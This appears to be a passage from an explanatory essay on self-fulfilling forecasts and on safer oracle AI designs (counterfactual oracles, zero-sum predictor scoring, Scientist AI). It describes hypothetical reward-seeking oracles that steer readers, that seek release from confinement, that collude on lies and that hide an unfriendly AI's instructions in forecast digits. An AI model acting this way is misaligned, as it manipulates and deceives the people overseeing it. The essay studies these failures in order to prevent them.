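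The test checks only whether the model ranks patients correctly. The stated 40% chance of survival for fast-growing tumours is now too high, so it is not self-confirming. If the hospital retrains the model on its new records, the model will predict 20%. That prediction will be exactly right, and no other can be, because any figure up to 50% leads to no radiotherapy and 20% survival, while any higher figure leads to radiotherapy and 40% survival. The unannounced outcome is 40%. In Armstrong's example, the correct answer differed from the unannounced outcome only because the donor had a peculiar habit, but here a fairly ordinary treatment rule is enough.

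If the hospital instead treated everyone whose predicted chance was above 30%, predictions of 40% and 20% would both be self-confirming. A model trained on the old records would predict 40%, and the patients would keep their treatment. If a model started at 20%, the patients would go untreated and the results would keep matching the prediction. The 20% prediction would also get a better quadratic score, because its expected loss is 0.16, compared with 0.24 for the 40% prediction.

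van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simple setting, a model whose stated probabilities are right both before and after a hospital starts using it is useless for choosing treatments. Either the hospital treats everyone as it did before, or the changes in treatment make no difference. They also point out that a fall in accuracy can be good news. If doctors give a protective drug to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, those patients have fewer heart attacks and the model ranks patients less well. A hospital that watched only the accuracy score might keep the harmful radiotherapy model and drop the useful heart model. To find out which model helps, they recommend giving it to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, then comparing how their patients fare.

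Whether a gloomy forecast confirms or defeats itself depends largely on whether its readers give up or help. Fybish and Susnjak note that predictions of death can lead doctors to stop life-saving treatment, whereas predictions that a patient will soon be back in hospital can lead staff to arrange extra care that keeps the patient at home. *Performative paternalism* (2025) discusses a larger self-defeating case, in which forecasts of a worsening COVID-19 epidemic could prompt the public and governments to take precautions the forecasters had not allowed for.

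### Do self-fulfilling prognoses happen in real hospitals?

The worry is clearest for patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Many die after doctors who expect a poor recovery withdraw life support. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (2021) describes Hans, a 62-year-old in this position, whose family and doctor agree to stop treatment. The decision may be reasonable, but Hans will die whether or not the prognosis was right, so nobody will find out if it was wrong.

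*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If Hans would have died anyway, his prognosis changed only how his death came about, and it fails Biggs's test because a different belief would have led to the same result. The hospital's records look the same for both kinds of prophecy.

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many such patients might have recovered. They studied 1,431 patients from one centre who had died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or whose organs had failed or hearts had stopped again. Three or four specialists reviewed each case, and each separately judged the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

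In 913 cases, or 64%, at least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more. That is a low threshold, and one specialist's estimate was enough to meet it. All the specialists put the chance at 1% or more in only 227 cases, and at 10% or more in only 18. The specialists had also trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw life support, so the same pessimism may have influenced their estimates.

*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct check. It followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had recovered well. Of the 16 patients who had two or more bad test results at the end of the second week, none recovered well. That supports the doctors,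 but the group is small. Even if one in six such patients could recover, a group of 16 would show no recoveries about 5% of the time.

Early tests were less reliable. Among patients who later recovered well, 5 of the 29 tested in the first week had lost their eye reflexes, and 2 of 19 had a very abnormal brain recording. Goetze and colleagues note that most withdrawals of life support happen about three to ten days after the arrest, which overlaps with the period when a single test is most likely to mislead. So the self-fulfilling error probably does occur, but mainly when doctors decide early on little evidence.

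A study of brain haemorrhage points the same way. Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues (2021) report in *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose* that survival at their centre improved markedly after it introduced a new package of early care, and that a fall in first-day do-not-resuscitate orders accounted for at least part of the improvement. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes over the same years may have contributed.

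In all three studies of real patients, the prognosis came from doctors and their tests. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that used a machine's predictions. An algorithm flagged cancer patients who had at least a 10% chance of dying within 180 days. Doctors received weekly lists of these patients, a text message on the morning of each appointment, and emails comparing their record with their colleagues'. Clinics began using the system at different, randomly assigned times, and the trial covered 20,506 patients.

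In a trial that gave doctors an algorithm's predictions of death along with reminders, recorded conversations about the patient's wishes rose from 3.4% to 13.5% of appointments with flagged patients. They also rose from 0.9% to 3.0% of appointments with patients the algorithm hadn't flagged. Among all patients who died, the share who received cancer drugs in their last two weeks fell from 10.4% to 7.5%, but the fall was smaller and not statistically significant among those who had been flagged. So doctors do change what they do after a machine predicts a death, but the trial can't separate the effect of the predictions from that of the reminders.

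Manz and colleagues didn't compare survival, so we don't know whether the predictions changed anyone's chance of dying. The predictions may have changed only how people spent their last weeks, which most doctors would count as a benefit.

Using a prognosis to ration treatment can also preserve an outdated belief about who would survive. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical model used to deny an artificial lung to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival, including people who have had a stem-cell transplant. If the technology later improves enough to save these patients, the model's records won't show the improvement, because none of them will have received the treatment.

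### Have AI forecasting errors spread to people?

People can also respond to a machine's prediction by changing their own forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for this among users of the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro first gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions whose answers were already known. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. If these figures are right, a reader who consults three AI systems gets little more independent information than a reader who consults one.

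The figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "about 50%" to everything, for unrelated reasons, would have almost perfectly correlated errors. A fairer comparison would be with people's errors on the same questions.

Spiro then took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and tested whether the Metaculus crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts. The crowd had moved slightly towards them, but it was also moving towards the truth as news came in. After allowing for this, Spiro estimated that the crowd moved 0.23 percentage points towards the models' forecasts for every ten points separating it from them, a result compatible with no influence.

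This is weak evidence that AI errors haven't spread. If the true effect were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. More seriously, the later crowd forecasts date from early 2023, before any of the three models existed, so nobody on Metaculus could have read the answers whose influence Spiro was looking for. These forecasters also had little reason to defer to a machine, because their combined forecasts had a quadratic loss of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model.

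Spiro also compared errors by topic. Before ChatGPT, people tended to overestimate the same kinds of event that the models now overestimate, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. The resemblance disappeared afterwards, but five topics are too few to tell whether this change was due to chance. The earlier match suggests that the models learned some human errors from human writing. A reader who shares those errors may mistake a matching forecast from the model for independent confirmation.

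None of these systems chose an answer for the effect it would have, so the reactions in these studies are ones that predictions produce by accident. Naito and Shirado's program gave a fixed answer, the cancer algorithm estimated risks from patients' records, and Spiro's models answered questions about events that were already over. Trials of chatbots that argue for a view do test deliberate influence, but the chatbots are meant to change opinions, not to make a forecast come true. A system that could compare many possible answers might find one with a much larger effect on its readers, as the search over 101 answers did in Armstrong's simulation, but these experiments don't show how much larger.

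## Can an oracle be built so that it gains nothing by steering its readers?

Designers can't stop people from responding to an oracle's answers, and usually wouldn't want to, because people ask questions to decide what to do. But designers can change how they grade the oracle, what they let people ask it, and how it chooses when several answers would be correct. Each remedy has a drawback, often that readers lose some information they wanted.

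### Grading only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke planned for a worst case in which the oracle is extremely intelligent and pursues only its reward. They also assumed that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement, which would earn it the highest reward. If its designers graded it in the ordinary way, it would give that answer.

Their main design is the counterfactual oracle. After it answers a question, a random process decides what happens to the answer. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer. In rare cases, called erasures, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for how accurately its stored answer predicted it.

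The oracle gains nothing by influencing readers, because it is rewarded only when its answer has no influence. For example, the founder's startup has a 0.4 chance of success if the oracle tells her nothing. When the oracle's answer is erased, her chance is 0.4 whatever the answer was, so the expected quadratic loss from answering p is (p − 0.4)² + 0.24, which is lowest at p = 0.4. Under ordinary grading, the best answers were 0 and 1, because each made the result easier to predict.

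More generally, if the reward is a proper scoring rule, the oracle does best by giving the average outcome expected when nobody reads its answer. The proof is short, but it assumes that the oracle can't fool the automatic grader and that nothing leaks out after an erasure. Erasures must also be unpredictable. If the oracle could tell in advance which answers people would read, it would have no incentive to make those answers honest.

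After an erasure, the operators also must not put the same question to a second oracle and read its answer, however tempting that is when somebody wanted the erased answer. If the first oracle predicted that they would do this, its answer would describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer and been influenced by it. The same problem arises if several companies run their own oracles, since erasing one forecast of a share price changes little when investors have read five others.

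The automatic grader also needs an outcome to check. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, the oracle has a reason to answer well only if someone tries the treatment when an erasure happens.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on their 26 imaginary companies, whose profits without a forecast range from 0 to 25. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits, giving it feedback only when its forecast was erased. Its error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones, because publication changes the profits. For example, the company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 once the oracle publishes 6, and the training doesn't reward the oracle for finding the self-confirming forecast of 10.5. Even a perfectly trained oracle of this kind would publish forecasts that are too low by 3.75 on average, compared with an average profit of 12.5 without a forecast.

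Heitzig objects that people who ask a question and read the answer are never in the world that the answer describes, so if the outcome depends on what they believe, the oracle has told them about the wrong world. Armstrong (2019) argues the opposite in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, saying that readers of a counterfactual prediction know exactly what it means, whereas a self-confirming prediction could be almost anything unless they understand the world very well.

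Which of them is right depends on what the reader wants to know. A school district looking for pupils who need help wants to know who would fail to graduate without it, so the oracle should predict the unannounced outcome. The founder wants to know what will happen to her company now that her investors have read the forecast, so 0.4 is the wrong answer for her.

An oracle with no reason to steer its readers can still harm them. In the hypothetical cancer hospital, a counterfactual oracle would correctly report a 40% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. Because that is below the hospital's 50% threshold, the hospital would still deny them the radiotherapy that was helping them.

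Armstrong also showed that the design works without rewards. Suppose a program continues a series of observations, and a mark appears in its records whenever an erasure has happened. The operators can have it predict every observation as if the mark had just appeared, then compare this with a prediction made without that assumption to see how much an answer might change events. The difference is zero for the comet and 4.5 for the company that would have made 6. But the comparison covers only the predicted quantity, so it would not show the harm to pupils whose teachers had given up on them.

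### Erasing the answer only in a model

If the operators actually erase one answer in a hundred, they lose that answer, and the oracle learns nothing from the other 99. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a method that avoids both problems. A system builds a model of the world that deliberately differs from the real one, works out which action does best in that model, and then performs that action in the real world.

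Holtman introduces the idea with a game in which a player adds the numbers on a green die and a red die. The altered model of the game changes only the red die, which now has a six on every face. For an oracle, the altered model is a world in which nobody reads the answer. The oracle finds the answer that would score best in that world, and real people then read it.

The drawback is that the result now depends entirely on the model. Suppose an oracle of this kind publishes a forecast of 6 and the company makes 7.8. Suppose also that this profit equals 60% of the forecast plus 70% of what the company would have made if the forecast had not been published. A model with the correct percentages gives an unpublished profit of 6. A model that uses 50% of the forecast instead gives about 6.9. Actually erasing the forecast would expose the mistake, because the company would then make 6.

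### Limiting the answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that its designers believe are safe. People always read the answer, and their reading it can still make it true, as happened with "up" or "down" in the stock market story.

For example, the oracle might have to name the company whose shares will do best next week. Its reward depends on where that company finishes, from 1 for first place to 0 for last. This works well if the best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it, a property that Armstrong and O'Rourke call "top answer preserving".

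Many questions lack this property. Suppose the oracle has to name the most profitable of the 26 companies, and being named raises a company's profit by 30%. The best company would make 25 without being named, but a company that would have made 20 makes 26 if the oracle names it. Six companies would come first if named, so the oracle would get full marks for naming any of them.

The reward must also cover only one question at a time. Otherwise the oracle could give a series of individually harmless answers that add up to something dangerous. For the same reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against splitting a long answer between two oracles, unless the operators can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

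Some answers can't be checked in any obvious way. If the oracle names the research project most likely to succeed, and a funder backs only that project, the funder has nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random from the candidates and rewarding the oracle for how much better its own choice does. The funder can compare the two projects by any standard, including personal opinion, but has to pay for a second project each time.

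### Forecasting each response separately

Designers can ask the oracle what would happen under each possible response to its answer, instead of hiding the answer. Climate scientists already do this when they forecast temperatures for several levels of greenhouse gas emissions.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives a simplified example about COVID-19. The government orders social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half. Without distancing there are always many infections, and with it there are always few. Any single forecast of that probability is wrong, because a forecast above one half leads to few infections and a lower one leads to many. But the pair of forecasts "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does after reading it.

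The paper proves that a correct set of conditional forecasts is guaranteed to exist only when the response accounts for every way the forecast could be connected to the outcome.

The simpler way is for the answer to affect the outcome directly. The founder could ask for her chance of success if she raises two million dollars, but the answer might also change how hard her staff work. She would have to include their effort in the condition too.

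The other way is a hidden cause that affects both the response and the outcome. Suppose her investors have private information about the company. If they invest despite a discouraging forecast, they probably know something good, but we learn little about what they know if they invest after an encouraging one. Her chance of success, given that they invested, therefore depends on the forecast, even if the forecast affects only their decision.

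The usual scoring rules generally still don't encourage an oracle to report correct forecasts, so the paper proposes two other ways to reward it. The first applies to decisions and rewards the oracle partly for how well things turn out for the person deciding, so somebody has to specify what that person wants. The second grades the oracle only on an estimate of how far its forecast was from the actual probability.

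The expected quadratic loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where q is the actual chance, and an oracle gains from steering by shrinking the second term. Suppose two independent companies in exactly the same position receive the same forecast p, and their results y₁ and y₂ are 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the oracle's loss is the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂), its expected loss is (p − q)², with no second term. For the founder, the answers 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would then each have an expected loss of zero, and an answer of 1 would do slightly worse instead of better.

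But this calculation needs two matching cases, and the founder has only one company. It also leaves her three correct answers exactly tied.

### Making predictors compete

An oracle that makes conditional forecasts can still lie about an option to keep people from choosing it, as in the earlier example of a manager choosing between two projects. Hudson gives a medical example in which a hospital provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90% without the care and 20% with it.

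If the hospital asks for a single forecast of the death rate, the oracle scores best by answering exactly 70%. This is just low enough for the hospital to deny the patients extra care, and 90% of them die. If the hospital asks for separate forecasts with and without the care, the oracle scores best by forecasting 90% without it and an even higher rate with it. The hospital then withholds the care, so the 90% forecast comes true and nobody tests the other one, which is false.

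Hudson's remedy is to consult at least two predictors and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. If the hospital chooses the more predictable option, every predictor's own score improves, but the improvements cancel out. A predictor can end up with a positive score only by being more accurate than the others about whatever the hospital chooses.

For example, suppose the manager is choosing between project A, which would succeed half the time, and project B, which would succeed a quarter of the time. The manager believes the more favourable forecast for each project and picks the project that looks better. If both predictors falsely say that A would succeed only 20% of the time, the manager chooses B and both score zero. If one of them instead tells the truth about A, the manager chooses A, and the honest predictor gains about 0.22 points on average at the other's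 expense. A predictor also loses by exaggerating. If it says that B would succeed 60% of the time, the manager chooses B, and an honest rival gains about 0.25 points on average.

Hudson proves that this works whenever there are two or more predictors and all of them know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium (where no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts), the manager chooses the best option and the forecasts for that option are honest. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form achieve this result. An incentive for honesty is therefore unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build it in.

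The guarantee is weaker for options that nobody chooses. Predictors don't gain by lying about those, but they aren't penalized for small errors either. If the manager sometimes picks at random among the acceptable options, predictors have a reason to be honest about all of them, and the manager never has to risk an option that looks disastrous.

The options also need enough detail. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor could still influence the choice of dish by saying that the diner won't enjoy the meal, which makes the diner more likely to order a cheap one. More detail means more options, but Hudson shows that the search can stay short. By repeatedly splitting the options in half, the diner could find the best of 1,000 meals in about ten comparisons.

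Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a simulated user chose an action after seeing the forecasts. Hudson deliberately rewarded the models during training for influencing the user's choice, which ordinary gradient descent would not do. Without the zero-sum score, the models became more accurate about the chosen action and less accurate overall, because they steered the user towards actions that were easy to predict. The user's results stopped improving earlier and at a lower level than with the zero-sum score.

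In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer and compared zero-sum training with removing the reward for influence. One version of the zero-sum score, which used two slightly different forecasts from the same model, removed the steering faster and more completely than removing the reward did. Hudson suggests that the small differences helped because the more accurate forecast would score better if its action was chosen.

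The main theoretical weakness is the assumption that all the predictors have the same information. The experiment with slightly different forecasts is encouraging, but those differences were random noise, and real predictors might each know something the others don't.

The two predictors could also collude. If both tell the same lie, they both score zero, just as they would if both told the truth. Either could score higher by telling the truth while the other lied. But if developers used two copies of a system that had picked up some aim other than scoring well, both copies might keep telling the same lie.

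### Reporting a range by a fixed rule

Heitzig handles the tie between 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 by having the oracle report a set of values determined by a rule. People still respond to the answer, but the oracle has no choice to make.

This requires a definition of a correct set. The obvious definition is that a set is correct if it contains the chance of success after people have read it. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 always meets this definition, and 0.1 alone and 0.9 alone also meet it, so the oracle would still have to choose among them.

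Heitzig's definition is stricter. A reader who receives a set may narrow it down and act on only part of it. Whichever part she acts on, the resulting chance must be in the set. Every value in the set must also result from acting on some part of it. In symbols, if f(C) is the chance of success after the oracle announces the set C, a correct set satisfies

C = { f(C′) : C′ is part of C }.

The empty set counts as a part, and stands for giving no answer. For the founder, f of the empty set is 0.4.

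The smallest correct set can be built up step by step:

1. Start with the result of giving no answer, which is 0.4.
2. Add the result of announcing 0.4, which is about 0.31.
3. Add the results of announcing 0.31 alone, which is about 0.23, and both values together, which is about 0.27.
4. Continue in the same way, and include any values that the results approach without reaching.

(The result for both values depends on how people react to ambiguity. Heitzig assumes that a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls her chance back towards 0.4.)

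For the founder, this rule gives every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered values up to 0.40. The set doesn't include 0.8 or 0.9, because the process starts at 0.4 and never rises past the threshold at 0.8. Heitzig's alternative rule gives the smallest correct set that contains 0.4 and all three self-confirming answers. That set runs from 0.10 to 0.90.

Heitzig proves that a smallest correct set always exists and is never empty, even when the reaction function has jumps and no single number would be correct. If the answer has no influence, the set contains only the ordinary probability. The proof uses the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which applies to operations where enlarging the input set never shrinks the output set.

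He also proves a simpler result for oracles that may report only an unbroken range. It holds if the reaction function is continuous, higher forecasts never lead to lower chances, and a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the values inside it. The oracle's answer then runs from the outcome with no information to the self-confirming value that repeated questions would eventually reach. For a founder who met these conditions, the range would be 0.1 to 0.4. The founder in his example doesn't meet them, because of how she reacts to ambiguity.

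An obvious objection is that she learns almost nothing from "between 10% and 90%". Heitzig accepts that his alternative rule gives a wider answer in exchange for treating all the self-confirming values alike. A less obvious problem is that the choice between outcomes has passed from the oracle to whoever picks the rule. According to his formula, her chance of success is about 0.22 if she reads the first set and 0.41 if she reads the second.

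Applying the rule also requires knowing how people would respond to sets the oracle has never announced. Heitzig lists this as an open question, since we can observe the outcome only for the answer the oracle actually gives.

### Separating prediction from the choice of answer

Scientist AI combines several of these ideas. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggested that the system could make its predictions for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. This resembles the counterfactual oracle, and Heitzig's objection applies to it too. Bengio and colleagues also proposed using a second copy of the system as a guardrail, which would hold back answers likely to influence the world in unethical ways, for example by swaying an election.

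The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues has two parts. A predictor estimates probabilities, including those of the possible effects of releasing a particular answer. A separate layer of ordinary software, called the scaffold, selects which answer to release. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after a release.

The predictor has to treat a released answer as an intervention, a change made to the world from outside, and not as evidence about the world. Suppose it is evaluating a forecast of zero profit. If it treated the forecast as evidence, it might infer that the company was already in trouble, because an accurate system would forecast zero only for a failing company. An intervention leaves the existing accounts unchanged, so the forecast can affect the result only through the reactions of the owner and other readers.

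The scaffold then looks for a self-confirming answer, which is one the predictor would still give after taking the answer's release into account. If there are several, the scaffold must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. If there are none, it can release the answer that comes closest to being self-confirming.

The guardrail compares the odds of a specified harm if the scaffold releases an answer with the odds if it stays silent. Suppose the designers count the failure of the founder's company as a harm. The odds of failure are 1.5 to 1 if the scaffold stays silent, 9 to 1 if it releases 0.1, and 1 to 9 if it releases 0.9. A scaffold that chose the safest self-confirming answer would therefore release 0.9.

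The designs therefore give her very different answers, and her chance of success depends on which one she uses.

| Design | What the founder reads | Her chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| Heitzig's smallest set | 0.10 to 0.26, plus separate values up to 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Heitzig's alternative set | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Scientist AI, if failure counts as a harm | 0.9 | 0.90 |

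With Scientist AI, the designers steer the founder openly, through a rule that others can inspect, even though the predictor gains nothing from it. That seems a good way to save a company, but applying the same rule to an election would require someone to decide which result counts as a harm. Heitzig offers his sets as a criterion the scaffold could use without favouring any outcome, though he notes that the scaffold releases a single answer while his method gives a set.

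Bengio and colleagues use a small example to illustrate the behavior their training conditions are meant to exclude. A counter moves one step left or right each turn. The chance that it moves right equals the probability the predictor announces for that move, as long as the announced probability is between a quarter and three quarters. Every announcement in that range makes itself correct, so a predictor could push the counter in either direction without being wrong.

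Their condition requires the predictor to respond to mirror-image situations in mirror-image ways, because nothing in its data distinguishes left from right. If it pushes the counter right at position 3, it must push it left at position −3. This rules out steering towards position 5, which would require a push to the right from both places. It allows steering towards position 0, because the pushes towards 0 from the two places are mirror images. They prove that an ideal predictor, which draws exactly the right conclusions from its data, satisfies the condition. A real predictor would satisfy it only approximately.

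Their main theorem concerns imperfect predictors. It considers groups of predictors with similar accuracy and bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous one:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues say neither R nor C can be calculated directly in practice.

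They argue that R is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 separate messages to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, 1 in 10^20,000 predictors would make all 10,000 errors. Real errors might well be related, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

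This argument doesn't cover the harms in many of the oracle stories. A single honest forecast can start a bank run. In cases like that, safety depends on the guardrail and the scaffold's criteria. Bengio and colleagues have to assume that an ideal predictor with a guardrail would be safe enough over its whole period of use, because many releases that each add an acceptable risk could still add up to a large one. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection, to be combined with independent checks and controls on the rest of the system.

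## Can a dangerous message reach readers through an oracle that has no aims?

An oracle that gains nothing by influencing its readers can still give them text that somebody else wrote to influence them. This problem came up in 2019, when Armstrong offered $1,000 in a forum post called *Contest* for safe and useful questions to put to an oracle.

The forum user cousin_it suggested asking a counterfactual oracle to predict a message. The people who run the oracle promise that after an erasure they will get through the following week without the answer, then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. An automatic system grades the oracle by how closely its stored answer matches that message. Usually no erasure happens, and they read the answer at once, which gives them a week's news in advance. cousin_it thought the message might contain scientific papers, the locations of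 disasters or lottery numbers. (The oracle could include only what it can work out at the start of the week, which presumably rules out the lottery.)

Another entrant, Wei Dai, proposed asking an oracle for the best future posts on the Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety. Somebody asked what would happen if another AI had written some of those posts to manipulate people. One suggestion was to have the oracle predict posts on a private forum instead.

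### How the message gets through

cousin_it saw a similar flaw in the message proposal. It involves an unfriendly AI, meaning a powerful system whose aims conflict with people's. Suppose people ask their question on a Monday.

1. The oracle works out what would happen in a week when nobody reads its answer.
2. On the Thursday of that silent week, somebody builds an unfriendly AI, which takes control of the message people had planned to write.
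3. The AI writes a message that suits its own aims, such as a persuasive research paper with instructions that would lead readers to build the same AI.
4. The oracle predicts this message, because that is the accurate answer.
5. No erasure happens, so people read the message on Monday. If they follow the instructions, the AI exists in their world too, perhaps days earlier than it otherwise would.

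Here the oracle only has to predict honestly, whereas in the story of the SUPERINT figure it had to search for an answer that would come true.

If the AI probably won't arise, the result depends on how the oracle chooses among possible messages. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of arising during the week. An oracle that draws a message at random, in proportion to the probabilities, gives readers the AI's message one time in a hundred. An oracle that reports the most likely message could do worse. If people might write any of 10,000 equally likely messages and the AI would always write the same one, the AI's message has a 1% chance and each of the others has about a 0.01% chance, so the oracle reports the AI's message.

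### Relaying a message from further ahead

People may want news from more than a week in the future. At the end of the silent week, they could ask a second oracle about the following week and copy its answer into their own message. cousin_it called this a "bucket brigade" and advised against it, because an unfriendly AI anywhere along the chain could send a message back to the start. If such an AI has a one in a thousand chance of arising each week, the risk to readers is 0.1% for a one-week forecast and about 5% for a chain of 52 weeks.

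Armstrong pointed out that overlapping forecasts are enough to create the chain, even if nobody sets it up deliberately. Suppose an unfriendly AI would arise on day 10, and every oracle predicts two days ahead. On day 9, an oracle predicts day 11, when the AI is already in control, so its answer can contain the AI's instructions. Readers who follow them build the AI on day 9. On day 8, another oracle predicts day 10. Erasing its answer doesn't stop people from reading the day-9 answer, so the AI is still in control by day 10 and can put its instructions in the day-8 answer too. Readers then build the AI on day 8, and the same thing can happen on day 7.

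Each step requires readers to build the AI within about a day, because an AI that arrives after the forecast period can't affect the forecast. The chain is easier to believe if the forecasts cover months or years.

Armstrong's oracles forecast a quantity, such as a price, and pursue a reward. They hide the instructions in the least significant digits of the forecast, and the AI rewards them by making the price match. An oracle without aims would publish the same digits if it foresaw that the AI would set the price to match them.

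### What the argument needs

The oracle must be able to give long answers to pass on instructions for building an AI, because a "yes" or "no" can't contain them. cousin_it described a milder problem for oracles that choose from a short list. If people ask which of several plans to follow, and one would stop an unfriendly AI, a reward-seeking oracle may recommend a different plan because it expects the AI to win and give the oracle maximum reward.

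An unfriendly AI must also arise within the forecast's range, and it must be willing to act for the sake of a world that isn't its own. Its message doesn't benefit it in the silent week, because the people it wants to reach are in a world where no erasure happened. One participant compared this to counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in decision theory in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100 and explains that on heads it would have given you $10,000 if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. Once you know the coin landed tails, paying only loses you money, but people disposed to pay do better on average. An AI that wouldn't pay has no reason to write the message. But writing a message takes very little effort for an AI that already controls the world, so even a slight interest in other worlds might be enough.

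In Wei Dai's scenario about forum posts, an unfriendly AI might fill the forum with persuasive posts to win over readers in its own world. The oracle would then reproduce those posts for readers in the actual world, even if the AI had no information about the oracle.

The hostile writer doesn't have to be an AI either. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai lists problems that erasure leaves unsolved. One is that an unfriendly government might gain control of the data the oracle predicts.

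### Can the chain create an unfriendly AI, or only hasten one?

Armstrong concluded that the chain can only hasten an unfriendly AI, because it requires an AI that would have arisen even if every oracle had answered honestly. He is right if the AI was certain to arise, but if its arrival is a matter of chance, readers can end up with an AI they would otherwise have avoided. Suppose again that the AI has a 1% chance of arising in the silent week and that the oracle draws a message at random. One time in a hundred, readers receive the AI's message and build the AI. The rest of the time, it still has a 1% chance of arising. If these chances are independent and the message always works, reading the answer roughly doubles the risk, to 2%.

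cousin_it thought that oracles with long answers would probably make an unfriendly AI both likelier and sooner, and that people shouldn't use them. Another participant considered this too categorical, since such an oracle might still be the best option in some circumstances. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong awarded cousin_it $150 for finding the flaw.

### Precautions

The simplest precaution is to make only short-range forecasts. An AI is much less likely to arise, take over and rewrite a message within a few minutes than within a year, so Armstrong suggests allowing longer answers when the range is shorter. Leaving gaps between forecasts also helps. If no oracle's forecast covers a certain date, no message can pass from after that date to before it. But everyone in the world would have to observe the gap, and cousin_it expected people to bend such rules because longer-range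 forecasts would give them more power.

A pause after each erasure can break the chain with less lost use of the oracles. A seven-day forecast describes a week that begins with an erasure. If people always stop using oracles for the seven days after an erasure, that week contains no other forecasts that could bring in messages from later. Otherwise, they can use their oracles as often as they like. With one question a week and an erasure rate of 1%, they lose about one week of use every two years. But the pause doesn't block messages from an AI that arises within the seven days, and it works only if everyone else's oracles stop too.

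Another participant proposed asking questions whose answers a single message can rarely change. Suppose the operators want to know whether a line of research will succeed within a month, and there is a 1% chance that an unfriendly AI will write the reply. They ask whether the probability of "yes" is above 20% instead of reading a predicted reply. The AI controls only one percentage point of that probability, so it can change the answer only if the probability is already close to 20%.

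The general method comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one person. The operators sample a hundred predicted messages, ask a question about the collection, and add random noise to the answer. With enough noise, changing one message alters the probability of any answer by at most about 1%, so ten hostile messages could alter it by about 10%. A critic objected that this would rule out many of the most useful questions, and it's hard to see how anyone could read a research paper this way.

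### Several counterfactual oracles at once

Counterfactual oracles can also influence one another even when no unfriendly AI is involved. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle predicts the price as if nobody will read its own answer, but people will still read the other company's.

For example, suppose two oracles forecast the profit of the company in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model that would make 6 without a forecast. Investors who see only one forecast respond to that one, so when the first oracle's answer is erased, the profit is 4.2 plus 60% of the second oracle's forecast. The first oracle learns to predict this profit, and the second learns from the first's forecast in the same way. If both start at 6, their forecasts rise towards 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that a single counterfactual oracle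 has no incentive to give. Both answers are sometimes erased at once, but with a 1% erasure rate this lowers the final forecasts only to about 10.4. If the same random draw decided both erasures, the answers would always disappear together, and both oracles would learn to predict 6.

A single oracle can have a similar problem if it predicts a world in which it doesn't exist. People there would still want an answer, so they might build another oracle and ask it the same question. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that, to avoid this, the oracle would have to predict a world where oracles can't exist. They don't know how to train one to do this, and its predictions would describe a world very different from the real one.

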